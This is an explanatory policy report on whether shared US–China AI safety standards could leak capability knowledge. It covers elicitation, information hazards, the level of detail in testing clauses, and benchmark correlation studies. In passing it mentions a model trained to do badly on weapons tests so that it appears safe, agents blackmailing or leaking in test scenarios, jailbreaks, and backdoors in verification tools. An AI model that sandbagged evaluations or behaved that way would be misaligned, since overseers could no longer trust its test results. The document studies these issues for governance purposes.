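# Shared AI safety standards between rival states and the risk of transferring capability knowledge

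## What shared AI safety standards are and what a rival could learn from them

Shared AI safety standards are written rules for developing, testing and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems that organisations in more than one country agree to follow. Among allies, such rules largely concern convenience and trade, but among rivals, above all the United States and China, they also affect national security, because the expertise that makes an AI system safe overlaps with the expertise that makes it powerful. A government that sends specialists to help draft common rules may fear that the other side's specialists will learn about the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence and the know-how needed to build them. This is a current problem, since in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced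 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Protocols, standards and safety frameworks

A protocol is a written procedure or agreed practice, voluntary or binding, for developing, testing or running AI systems. Incident reporting is a simple example. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists what an incident protocol must specify: what counts as an AI incident, which types and sizes of incident a developer must report, what the report contains and who receives it. Writing such a protocol doesn't require knowing how to train a model. By early 2025 China had more practice with incident reporting than the United States. According to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary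 from the American policy research organisation RAND, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while policymakers in Washington were still discussing the idea.

A standard is a protocol or specification that a recognised body has adopted for common and repeated use. The formal definition in Electropedia (2013), the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also requires consensus, and according to a note there, standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Writing such a standard is codification, which means agreeing on and writing down what practitioners already know rather than discovering something new. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC (ISO/IEC, 2023), sets requirements for an AI management system,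 the policies and routines an organisation uses to keep its handling of AI responsible. The requirements apply both to firms that sell AI products and to firms that only use them.

Standards can prescribe steps or results. An outcome-based standard states the result each party must achieve and lets that party choose the method. For example, it might require a model to refuse nearly all requests for help with making a nerve agent, without specifying how the developer trains it to refuse.

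A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does if they appear. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The practice developed among Western companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier research finding that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. It also cites an observation that risk evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had moved closer to American and British ones.

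Companies write their own safety frameworks, though governments have begun to press them to do so. In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories agreed to take advice from governments and national AI safety institutes when deciding at what point a risk becomes unmanageable. National bodies also write guidance. RAND mentions two general guides to managing AI risk, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

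SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, develops international standards on AI. Its programme covers foundational standards, data, trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO lists 2017 as the year the committee was created and the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. More than seventy other committees, on subjects from railways to cinematography, have access to SC 42's documents, and organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization have liaison status. If an expert accidentally included a secret in a draft, it would soon reach people outside the committee.

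### Why a state might want its rival to follow the same rules

The main motive for sharing safety standards is self-interest. Failures of AI systems can cross borders, so the United States has reason to care how safe Chinese systems are. RAND's examples are the spread of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis that starts with the failure of an autonomous military system, and a large accident in AI systems on which the world economy depends. Bucknall and colleagues add that rivals often cooperate to make each other's behaviour more predictable, which lowers the chance that one side misreads the other and escalates. Careful testing also takes time and money, so a developer that does it may lose ground to one that does not, unless a common rule requires both to test.

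Some scientists think that part of the field carries little competitive risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, lists risk-management standards among the areas where cooperation could benefit all sides. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. Trade is another reason to share standards. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, lists the prevention of trade barriers and "facilitation of technological cooperation" among the benefits of standardisation. Export-control officials may see the second benefit as a risk.

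Making a rival's AI safer also carries risks. RAND likens safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage a driver to go faster. If China came to trust its AI systems more, it might put them into military use while they were still unreliable. This could happen even if the safety standard were already public, so it is a separate issue from the transfer of capability knowledge.

### Coordination and collaboration

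How much one side can learn depends on how closely the two sides work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" when parties acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals independently and in parallel, "collaboration" when they pursue a shared goal jointly, and "cooperation" to cover both. Their example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), endorsed by a representative of the European Union and ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China. The ministers affirmed a shared intention to guide AI towards beneficial uses, but the statement did not set up any joint work. Their example of collaboration is the American and British AI safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024.

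Once a shared standard exists, each side can apply it at home without meeting the other, but drafting it brings specialists from both sides together. They might pass on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and that documents do not capture. A drafting committee is probably a poor place to pick it up, since nobody there is training a model. Engineers could learn more from a joint testing exercise, where they watch each other work.

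Checking compliance with a standard can also pass knowledge to a rival. If a standard limits computing power, inspectors may have to visit data centres, where Bucknall and colleagues point out they could gather detailed information about the hardware and its vulnerabilities. Because inspections can be revealing even when the standard's text is harmless, an assessment of any proposal has to cover how the standard is drafted and how compliance is checked, as well as the text itself.

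### The forms of capability knowledge

Capability knowledge is know-how that helps someone build or run a more powerful AI system. Only some forms of it are of much use in a safety standard.

| Form | What it includes | Would a safety standard contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Algorithms, model designs, the settings that make a large training run succeed | Only where the safety technique is itself a training method |
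| Data recipes | Which data go in, in what proportions, after what filtering | Unlikely, beyond duties to document data or leave out hazardous material |
| Chip and cluster engineering | Getting thousands of processors to work as one machine | Unlikely in the text; inspection or security rules could touch on it |
| Elicitation techniques | Ways of drawing the best possible performance out of an existing model | Plausible in a detailed standard for testing |
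| Test results | Scores on particular abilities, and the failures behind them | Plausible where a standard obliges developers to report them |

The first three rows hold most of what a laboratory would need to build a frontier model from scratch, and a standard on risk management can leave out nearly all of it. Elicitation is harder to leave out, because testers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon have to push it as hard as a determined user would, or they will miss abilities it has. The more precisely a testing standard describes how to do this, the more a rival could learn from it about getting good performance from any model.

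Test results also show a rival what is achievable, and the tests themselves give it a target to aim at. RAND observes that an evaluation of how well a system assists cyberattacks could also be used to train that ability into a system. A standard that requires developers to test for offensive cyber ability and report serious findings to their own government reveals almost nothing, but one that includes the full set of test problems could reveal a good deal.

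### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in technical cooperation on AI safety. One is that the work advances the frontier for everyone through capability spillover, an increase in a system's general ability that comes as a side effect of work on its safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training then steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. Developers use RLHF to make models behave acceptably, but it also makes them perform better. A state that wanted to keep such a gain to itself has reason to regret sharing the research, even if both sides gain equally.

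The gain may also be unequal. A differential advance is a gain in capability that helps one side more than the other, and the leading side has the most to fear from it. Elicitation techniques can produce one. Researchers found that simply telling a language model to "think step by step" markedly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A leader that shared a trick like this before its rival had found it would improve the rival's models but not its own. RAND describes a less obvious way this could happen, through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In a few cases, interpretability findings have inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs are no safer, but they are most useful to developers who are short of computing hardware, such as Chinese companies under US export controls.

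Cooperation can expose secrets unrelated to building AI. Suppose two states want to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to their digital infrastructure. A serious estimate requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, so producing one together would show each state where the other's networks are weak.

Finally, cooperation may give the rival a chance to do harm. If two states jointly develop a tool for verifying compliance with an agreement, one of them could secretly build in a weakness, or backdoor, that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also warn that states and companies can use the process of setting standards to advance their own interests.

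The four risks come from reasoning about incentives, with some help from game theory, and the paper doesn't claim the list is complete. The list shows where to look for harm but doesn't measure how much occurs. In the paper's assessment, protocols are among the less challenging areas for cooperation. For a standard, the risk of differential advance matters most, because it is the way a text alone could shift the balance between two states, even without a shared laboratory or access to anyone's systems.

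### The question in testable form

A rival can nearly always learn something from a shared standard. It is more useful to ask what the rival would learn that it would not have known without the standard, and how much sooner it would learn it.

A shared safety standard can reduce the leader's head start on a piece of capability knowledge by however much sooner the rival acquires it because of the standard. Suppose a testing standard published in January describes an elicitation technique. If the rival's engineers already use it, the leader loses nothing. If they would have worked it out in September, the leader loses eight months. If they would never have found it, the loss has no fixed limit.

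Secrecy often only delays discovery, so the length of the delay matters. RAND concedes that China's skilled researchers are likely to find most of the same technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Losing an eight-month lead on a technique is a small loss if the technique only slightly raises test scores, but a large one if it halves the cost of training and the rival has the chips and engineers to use it.

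Knowledge that would have crossed the border anyway should not count against a shared standard. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, as Bucknall and colleagues report, and companies publish safety frameworks whether or not a treaty requires it. The United States might also learn from China, for example from its experience with incident reporting, and anything it learns about capability should be included when estimating how much a standard advances one country relative to the other.

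The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a standard. Theoretical argument bears on what codification can reveal in principle, and measurements on AI systems show how much safety work also increases capability. Data on how fast know-how spreads help to estimate T₀. Past cases of rivals helping each other with safety, existing standards and frameworks, and government rules and agreements show what states and companies have been willing to disclose. The record of standards bodies bears on the separate danger that a state shapes the rules in its own favour.

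## Why writing down known practice should reveal little

The theoretical case for sharing safety standards with a rival is that people who write down what everyone already does have nothing new to give away. Bucknall and colleagues make this case for protocols of all kinds, from informal best practices to formal standards. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A protocol codifies existing knowledge. Writing one is standardisation, not research, so it does not push the frontier forward.
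2. Knowledge that all parties already have gives none of them a relative gain when they write it down together.
3. Negotiators can keep the text general and avoid topics that would require sensitive detail.
4. A protocol on an established topic, written in general terms, therefore transfers very little capability knowledge.

The conclusion follows only for protocols that fit the description. The paper limits the first premise to "more established topics" and the second to areas where knowledge is actually shared. It also concedes that a very specific text could expose something sensitive. The argument therefore shows that negotiators can write a safe standard, but not that the standards they do write will be safe.

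A shared standard can be useful even if it reveals nothing new, because it can keep competitors from skimping on tests they already know how to run.

### How protocols compare with other kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues grade four areas of technical cooperation against the four risks, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
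|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Sharing infrastructure is riskier than sharing protocols because it gives partners working tools. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a harmful system, and software that speeds up safety research may speed up other research too. However, the paper notes that so much AI infrastructure already exists that another shared package may add little, and that partners who use the same system have a better chance of noticing if one of them makes a dangerous advance on it.

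Evaluations are more likely than protocols to reveal capability knowledge, because a good test of a dangerous ability needs elicitation techniques and often specialist knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. If the partners also run the test together, one side may get privileged access to the other's model, whereas drafting a protocol requires no access to either side's systems.

Verification should reveal almost as little as protocols do, because the parties can restrict a check to facts they have agreed to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew observation aircraft over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

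These categories overlap, which weakens the good grade for protocols. A standard for testing dangerous abilities is a protocol whose content is an evaluation, so it could belong in either row of the table. Standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold a model's abilities, are also hard to classify. The paper lists them under protocols but suggests that they could include joint research into new cryptographic methods, which would be discovery, and the first premise excludes discovery. The international work on cryptographic standards, also in the paper, is a better precedent because countries agreed on security frameworks while keeping their own implementations private.

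### Who already knows the practice

How much a standard reveals depends on who already knows the practice it describes. If a laboratory has published a testing method, the rival can already read about it, and a standard that repeats it reveals almost nothing. If laboratories in both countries have worked out the method privately, a standard gives neither country an advantage over the other, though it may help developers elsewhere. But if only a few American companies know the method, writing it into a standard reveals it to everyone else, even though the drafters are only codifying existing practice.

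In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) ask what American and Chinese experts could discuss in "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between people who do not represent their governments. Their main test is whether the information is already published. They consider it low-risk to discuss how to carry out risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), as long as nobody brings in non-public technical details.

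Knowledge that both sides hold privately is harder to handle. An American negotiator can't easily find out whether Chinese engineers know an unpublished technique, because asking about it would reveal that it exists. Public documents can partly help. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* compares more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries to find common ground. Such a comparison can show that both countries care about a topic, but not that their engineers know the same methods.

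Some supporters of dialogue also want the two sides to teach each other. Guest and Williams suggest that participants could explain good practices their counterparts don't yet know. They add that Chinese experts may have useful practices of their own, since an expert survey that Guest and Williams rely on seems to have included only people at Western institutions. A standard that came out of such a dialogue would not meet the second premise, because one side would have learned something from it. Whether that matters depends on how much the practice also raises capability, which researchers can measure on actual AI systems.

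Even a detailed text may transfer less knowledge than it seems to. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that scientific papers seldom convey the tacit knowledge needed to carry out a technique, and that this may be an important barrier to misuse. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of nuclear safety assistance also centers on tacit knowledge.

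### What a collection of public facts can add

A standard that contains only public methods might still help a rival by bringing them together or by showing which ones experts trust. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea, if a capable developer can work out the rest. The paper also describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing to an especially potent idea increases risk even though the idea is already public, because an adversary has many options to search through and the hint shortens the search.

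American officials have argued for decades about whether a collection of harmless facts can be a secret. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a handbook chapter based on a 1992 article, argues that it usually can't, because an adversary can put together the same collection from the same public pieces, so classifying it achieves nothing. The chapter also argues that releasing one unclassified item does zero damage to national security, so releasing many of them together does zero damage too.

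The US government, however, has sometimes withheld compilations of unclassified information, and courts have ruled both ways on whether it may. The Department of Defense once classified lists of unclassified report titles because it believed that the lists revealed trends in military research. In 1976, after a freedom of information request, a federal court ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries. In 1982, an appeals court let the Army withhold the full set of readiness ratings for 168 combat units, although Army regulations described the rating of a single unit as unclassified. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not.

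The handbook chapter makes an exception that matters for standards. An expert who picks out the reliable facts from public information adds something to it, unlike a clerk who only puts the facts in alphabetical order. The chapter quotes guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that, even when a compilation's contents are not secret, it may be secret that the compilation is complete for its purpose and that it represents "an official evaluation". A detailed testing standard would reveal both, because experts have selected its methods from a larger number and, by adopting the standard, endorse those methods as good enough for the job.

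A diplomatic text can convince a rival that a weapon is useful, even if it contains no instructions. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and this inspired Japan's own programme. An AI agreement that singled out one little-known ability as especially dangerous might have a similar effect, though a clause on cyberattacks would hardly surprise a government that already invests in them.

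How much a rival gains from a compilation depends largely on how capable it already is. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses researchers who assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially ordered DNA. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew this was possible, because others had assembled much larger genomes. Esvelt thought the danger came from news articles that explained the implications to everyone else. Lewis and colleagues use similar reasoning to draw a general rule. Sharing information that is easy to discover is fairly safe when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, since they probably have it already, but when there are many unskilled adversaries, it may help some of them past an obstacle they could not have overcome alone.

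Suppose researchers have published forty elicitation methods, only four of which work well, and one team needs a week to try each method. A country with ten capable teams can try all forty in four weeks. If a standard names the four good ones, the country needs only one week, saving three. A small group with a single team would need forty weeks without the standard and four with it, saving thirty-six. By this reasoning, a published standard that compiles known methods gives China's leading laboratories only a small head start but could help a criminal group much more.

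A standard that many countries have to accept will tend to include what they can all agree on, which may not be the best that the leading laboratory knows. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics can also lower the scientific quality of such work. Both problems make the standard's endorsement of a method a less reliable guide for a rival. However, Lewis and colleagues point out that information is more valuable to someone who can use it in place of a resource they lack. Chinese developers have limited access to advanced chips, so a standard that confirmed a way to get more out of the same hardware would help them more than might be expected from endorsing one of many public methods.

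### What the drafting meeting can reveal

Experts negotiating a text can reveal information that never appears in it. Guest and Williams distinguish between spreading knowledge of how to build more capable systems and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The codification argument applies mainly to the spread of know-how. Drafters are more likely to reveal a level of capability, because they can do so without describing any technique.

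If an American delegate mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, Chinese delegates may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the company's unreleased models are close to having it. They might draw the same inference if the Americans kept bringing up AI-designed biological weapons when the group discussed priorities. A delegate who explained in detail how a company audits its models could also reveal facts about their design or training data that would help others copy them.

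The drafting record can be revealing too. The handbook chapter describes a 1978 case over a request for the US National Security Council's list of its study and decision memoranda. Officials refused to release even the unclassified titles, arguing that a foreign analyst could use the full list to work out which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court let them withhold the chronological list but left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. A standards committee's files could contain a similar chronology, showing when each country first proposed a test for each ability, so a rival might learn more from them than from the finished standard.

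Knowing how far a rival has advanced does not show a country how to catch up. It can still help, because proof that something is possible makes it more worthwhile to try, as Bostrom notes about the nuclear bomb. It may also change how hard the two countries race. Guest and Williams report that formal models give conflicting results on the direction of this effect. In one model, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in a later one this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

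Delegations can prevent much of this leakage by agreeing on the agenda in advance and using only published research. Guest and Williams accept that this makes discussions of risk less productive, because participants can't mention what they have seen in unreleased models. Refusing to discuss one particular topic may also be unsafe, since Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Excluding all unpublished material therefore reveals less than refusing to discuss a single technique.

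### One clause at three levels of detail

A standard might require developers to test whether a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon. Its drafters could write that clause in at least three ways.

The shortest version of a standard states only the required result and lets each developer decide how to check for it. It requires the developer to establish before release that the model gives a novice no meaningful help with making a chemical weapon, and to withhold the model if it does.

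A longer version sets out a general procedure. The developer tests a copy of the model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, gives the testers tools and repeated attempts, and asks independent chemists to judge the answers. The developer then compares people who use the model with people who have only a search engine.

The most detailed version is a full recipe that includes the exact prompts, any extra training the model receives before the test, the software that connects the model to tools, the questions, the marking scheme and the pass mark.

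The table below extends Bucknall and colleagues' scale to the three versions.

| Version | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| General procedure | Minimal | Minimal if every step is public | Minimal | Minimal |
| Full recipe | Minimal to moderate | Moderate if it includes unpublished elicitation methods | Moderate or higher | Minimal to moderate |

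The result-only version reveals little beyond governments' concern about chemical weapons, which is already widely known. The general procedure is also close to harmless, because its steps are standard research practice and a competent laboratory could list most of them without help. Its grade would worsen if a drafter added a sentence about an unpublished way to get better answers from a model.

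Sharing the full recipe changes the assessment in every column. If its prompts and extra training work better than anything the rival has, the rival can apply them to its own models, perhaps for ordinary tasks as well as dangerous ones. The marking scheme reveals chemical knowledge, since it has to contain correct answers to questions that a weapon-maker might ask. A developer who wants a dangerous model can also use the questions to measure its progress, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them so that it appears safe. The frontier would advance least, because the leading laboratory already has the techniques it contributes.

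A standard can be detailed without being dangerous. For example, full instructions for testing whether a model produces false or biased statements could rely on published methods and would need no weapons knowledge. The harm in the chemical weapons clause comes from unpublished elicitation methods and sensitive test material, and drafters can leave both out of the shared text. Each country could keep its own test questions and apply the common procedure to them. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that let people run a test while the test data stay private.

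Drafters will still feel some pressure to add detail. Two countries that follow the same general procedure may get results that they can't compare, and Bucknall and colleagues themselves see room for more detailed protocols. Withholding detail can also hide mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence for safety reasons, believing that existing antitoxins did not work against it. When other laboratories obtained samples, their results contradicted that finding. A government that sees only a rival's statement that a model passed its tests similarly can't check whether the tests were any good.

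### RAND's case for staying with nontechnical topics

In January 2025, RAND was more cautious. It suggested that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, because many safety techniques are dual-use, meaning they can also be used for other purposes. For example, a developer can use human feedback to train a model to respect freedom and equality, or to promote Chinese Communist Party ideology. RAND's list of lower-risk subjects also includes lessons from running a safety institute and "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a specific precaution if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

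This advice is easy to follow, and it would exclude the full recipe in the example above. It may also exclude too much, since a general testing procedure is technical but reveals very little. Nontechnical subjects can also raise technical questions. RAND includes among them "red lines", the thresholds at which a system's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern. Two governments can agree on a red line in a sentence, but they need a test to know whether a model has crossed it, and then they face the same choice about how much detail to share. The amount of unpublished detail in a text is therefore a better guide to its risk than whether its subject is technical.

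RAND also sees a benefit in talks that produce no ambitious agreement. Meetings on safe subjects let American officials get to know their Chinese counterparts and build some trust, which could make closer cooperation possible if a crisis later required it.

### The seatbelt objection

RAND's worry that safer AI might tempt China to use it more boldly would apply even to a standard that revealed no secrets. RAND fears that bolder use could cause a military crisis, make China a stronger competitor, or lead to a serious accident there that affects other countries. American officials had a similar reason for not sharing devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches with Pakistan. They feared that Pakistan would feel secure enough to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. RAND concedes that cooperation on some nontechnical subjects could also encourage China to use AI more boldly.

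A protocol that extends nobody's knowledge could still give a government the confidence to deploy a system. Bucknall and colleagues' grades don't capture this problem well, because they depend on whether drafting a protocol extends knowledge. Their description of the first risk does, however, cover safety advances that make a system more suitable for deployment.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much a standard increases the use of AI. Suppose a country uses AI in ten critical roles, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident per year. It can expect 0.2 accidents a year. If a standard halves the chance to 1% and the number of roles stays the same, expected accidents fall to 0.1 a year. If the country responds by using AI in twenty roles, they return to 0.2, and with thirty they rise to 0.3. A standard that halves the risk of each use therefore increases expected accidents only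 if it leads the country to more than double its use.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a formal model of two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state gradually learns more about the technology. In every period it can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or gamble on a more powerful one, which improves its odds of winning but raises the danger of an accident that would hurt both states. A safety improvement makes each version less dangerous, but it can also lead a state to choose a more powerful one. In the model, the added danger from that choice sometimes outweighs the direct benefit, so the total risk rises. Once the technology is safe enough, however, further improvements always reduce the risk.

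That turning point comes sooner when the two states are more hostile. A state that badly wants to win may already be using the riskiest version, so a safety improvement can't lead it to take more risk. In the model, the seatbelt objection is therefore strongest when the states are only mildly opposed. The model is stylised, with two players and one prize, and it can't show where the United States and China fall on its scale of hostility.

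The best reply to the objection is that a safety standard can restrict deployment as well as make it safer. The result-only clause above forbids a developer to release a model that fails the test. If China complied with a similar clause for military systems, it could not deploy a system that had become somewhat safer but was still unreliable. A standard that codifies only what Chinese engineers already know can't make their systems much safer by teaching them anything, so most of its effect must come from the obligations it creates. A leading state can also ask for restraint in return for help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a formal model to show that a leading state can sometimes share discoveries in exchange for the other side's promise not to pursue one kind of technology, and that both sides then have reason to keep the bargain. When the rewards for winning are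 high, this works only if the gap between the two sides falls within certain limits.

The reply depends on compliance, which is hardest to check in military programmes. It also does not address the commercial part of the objection. Customers prefer reliable products, so a standard that made Chinese AI more trustworthy could help Chinese companies sell it. An American official who counts every Chinese gain as an American loss would still have a reason to reject the standard.

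## Measurements of how far safety work raises capability

Teaching a rival a safety practice does the leader little harm unless the practice also makes models more capable. Researchers have looked for this overlap by comparing many models to see whether the more capable ones also do better on safety tests. They have also run experiments, changing how a model is built, trained or prompted and measuring the effect. The experiments come closer to measuring how much safety work raises capability, but the comparisons cover far more safety topics.

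### Do safety tests measure capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

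1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Rescale each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1, and put the results in a table B with one row per model.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most (the first principal component, PC₁). The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
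3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. Then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

When no models are tied, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

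The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

| What the test is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
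| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
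| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. Scores rose with capability on tests of what a model knows about ethics, but not on tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a rule, because plausible arguments about which topics are separate from capability often turned out to be wrong.

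The choice of metric can also decide the result. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds two terms:

E[(P − c)²] + E[P(1 − P)]

The Brier score is the sum of two terms. The first measures calibration by comparing a model's confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The second shrinks towards zero as a model gets nearly everything right, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based only on the first term correlated at 0.20.

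Scores on WMDP, which tests weapons knowledge, correlate negatively with capability because more capable models know more biology, chemistry and computer security, and the benchmark counts that knowledge as unsafe. Without this reversed scoring, WMDP would track capability about as closely as the ETHICS benchmark does. A state worried about what its rival might learn should therefore look at the size of a correlation and ignore its sign.

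### Later studies

The 2024 study used models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which were later dropped as unreliable or too easy. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

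One example is BBQ, a bias benchmark that developers often report when they release a model. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or only because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests.

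Refusal was different because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency followed general ability. Desai and colleagues confirmed this difference using individual questions. They tested whether one underlying trait could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits could, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate traits improved the score by only 0.012 for an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the same as for two capability benchmarks, but by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal.

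Results are less consistent for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models and measured their general knowledge with two standard benchmarks. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation rose to 0.34 for jailbreak resistance and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks.

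Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* used a larger sample of 26 chat models, but its moderate correlations are still much less reliable than its very high ones.

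Two other works suggest that capability and safe behaviour are largely separate. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that capability and safe behaviour are only partly correlated. It notes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict.

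Taken together, the later work supports the 2024 finding for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Tests of behaviour show no stable pattern.

### Why a correlation is not a spillover

These correlations mostly show that capability raises safety scores. A government deciding whether to share safety knowledge needs to know whether the reverse is true, that is, whether safety work raises capability. A more capable model scores higher on tests of ethical knowledge, but teaching a model ethics may not improve its mathematics. Newer models also tend to be both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, so part of any correlation may reflect how the industry has developed.

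A high correlation between a safety measure and general ability can be a reason to worry less about sharing. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property closely follows general ability, it will probably improve in more capable models anyway. A rival that is already building better models would get most of the improvement without help. A low correlation does not guarantee that sharing is harmless, since a test of refusal could come with an unpublished prompting method that also works on ordinary tasks.

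All of these studies examine benchmarks or techniques rather than standards. To measure the effect of a standard, researchers would have to compare developers who had read it with similar developers who had not.

### Training with human feedback

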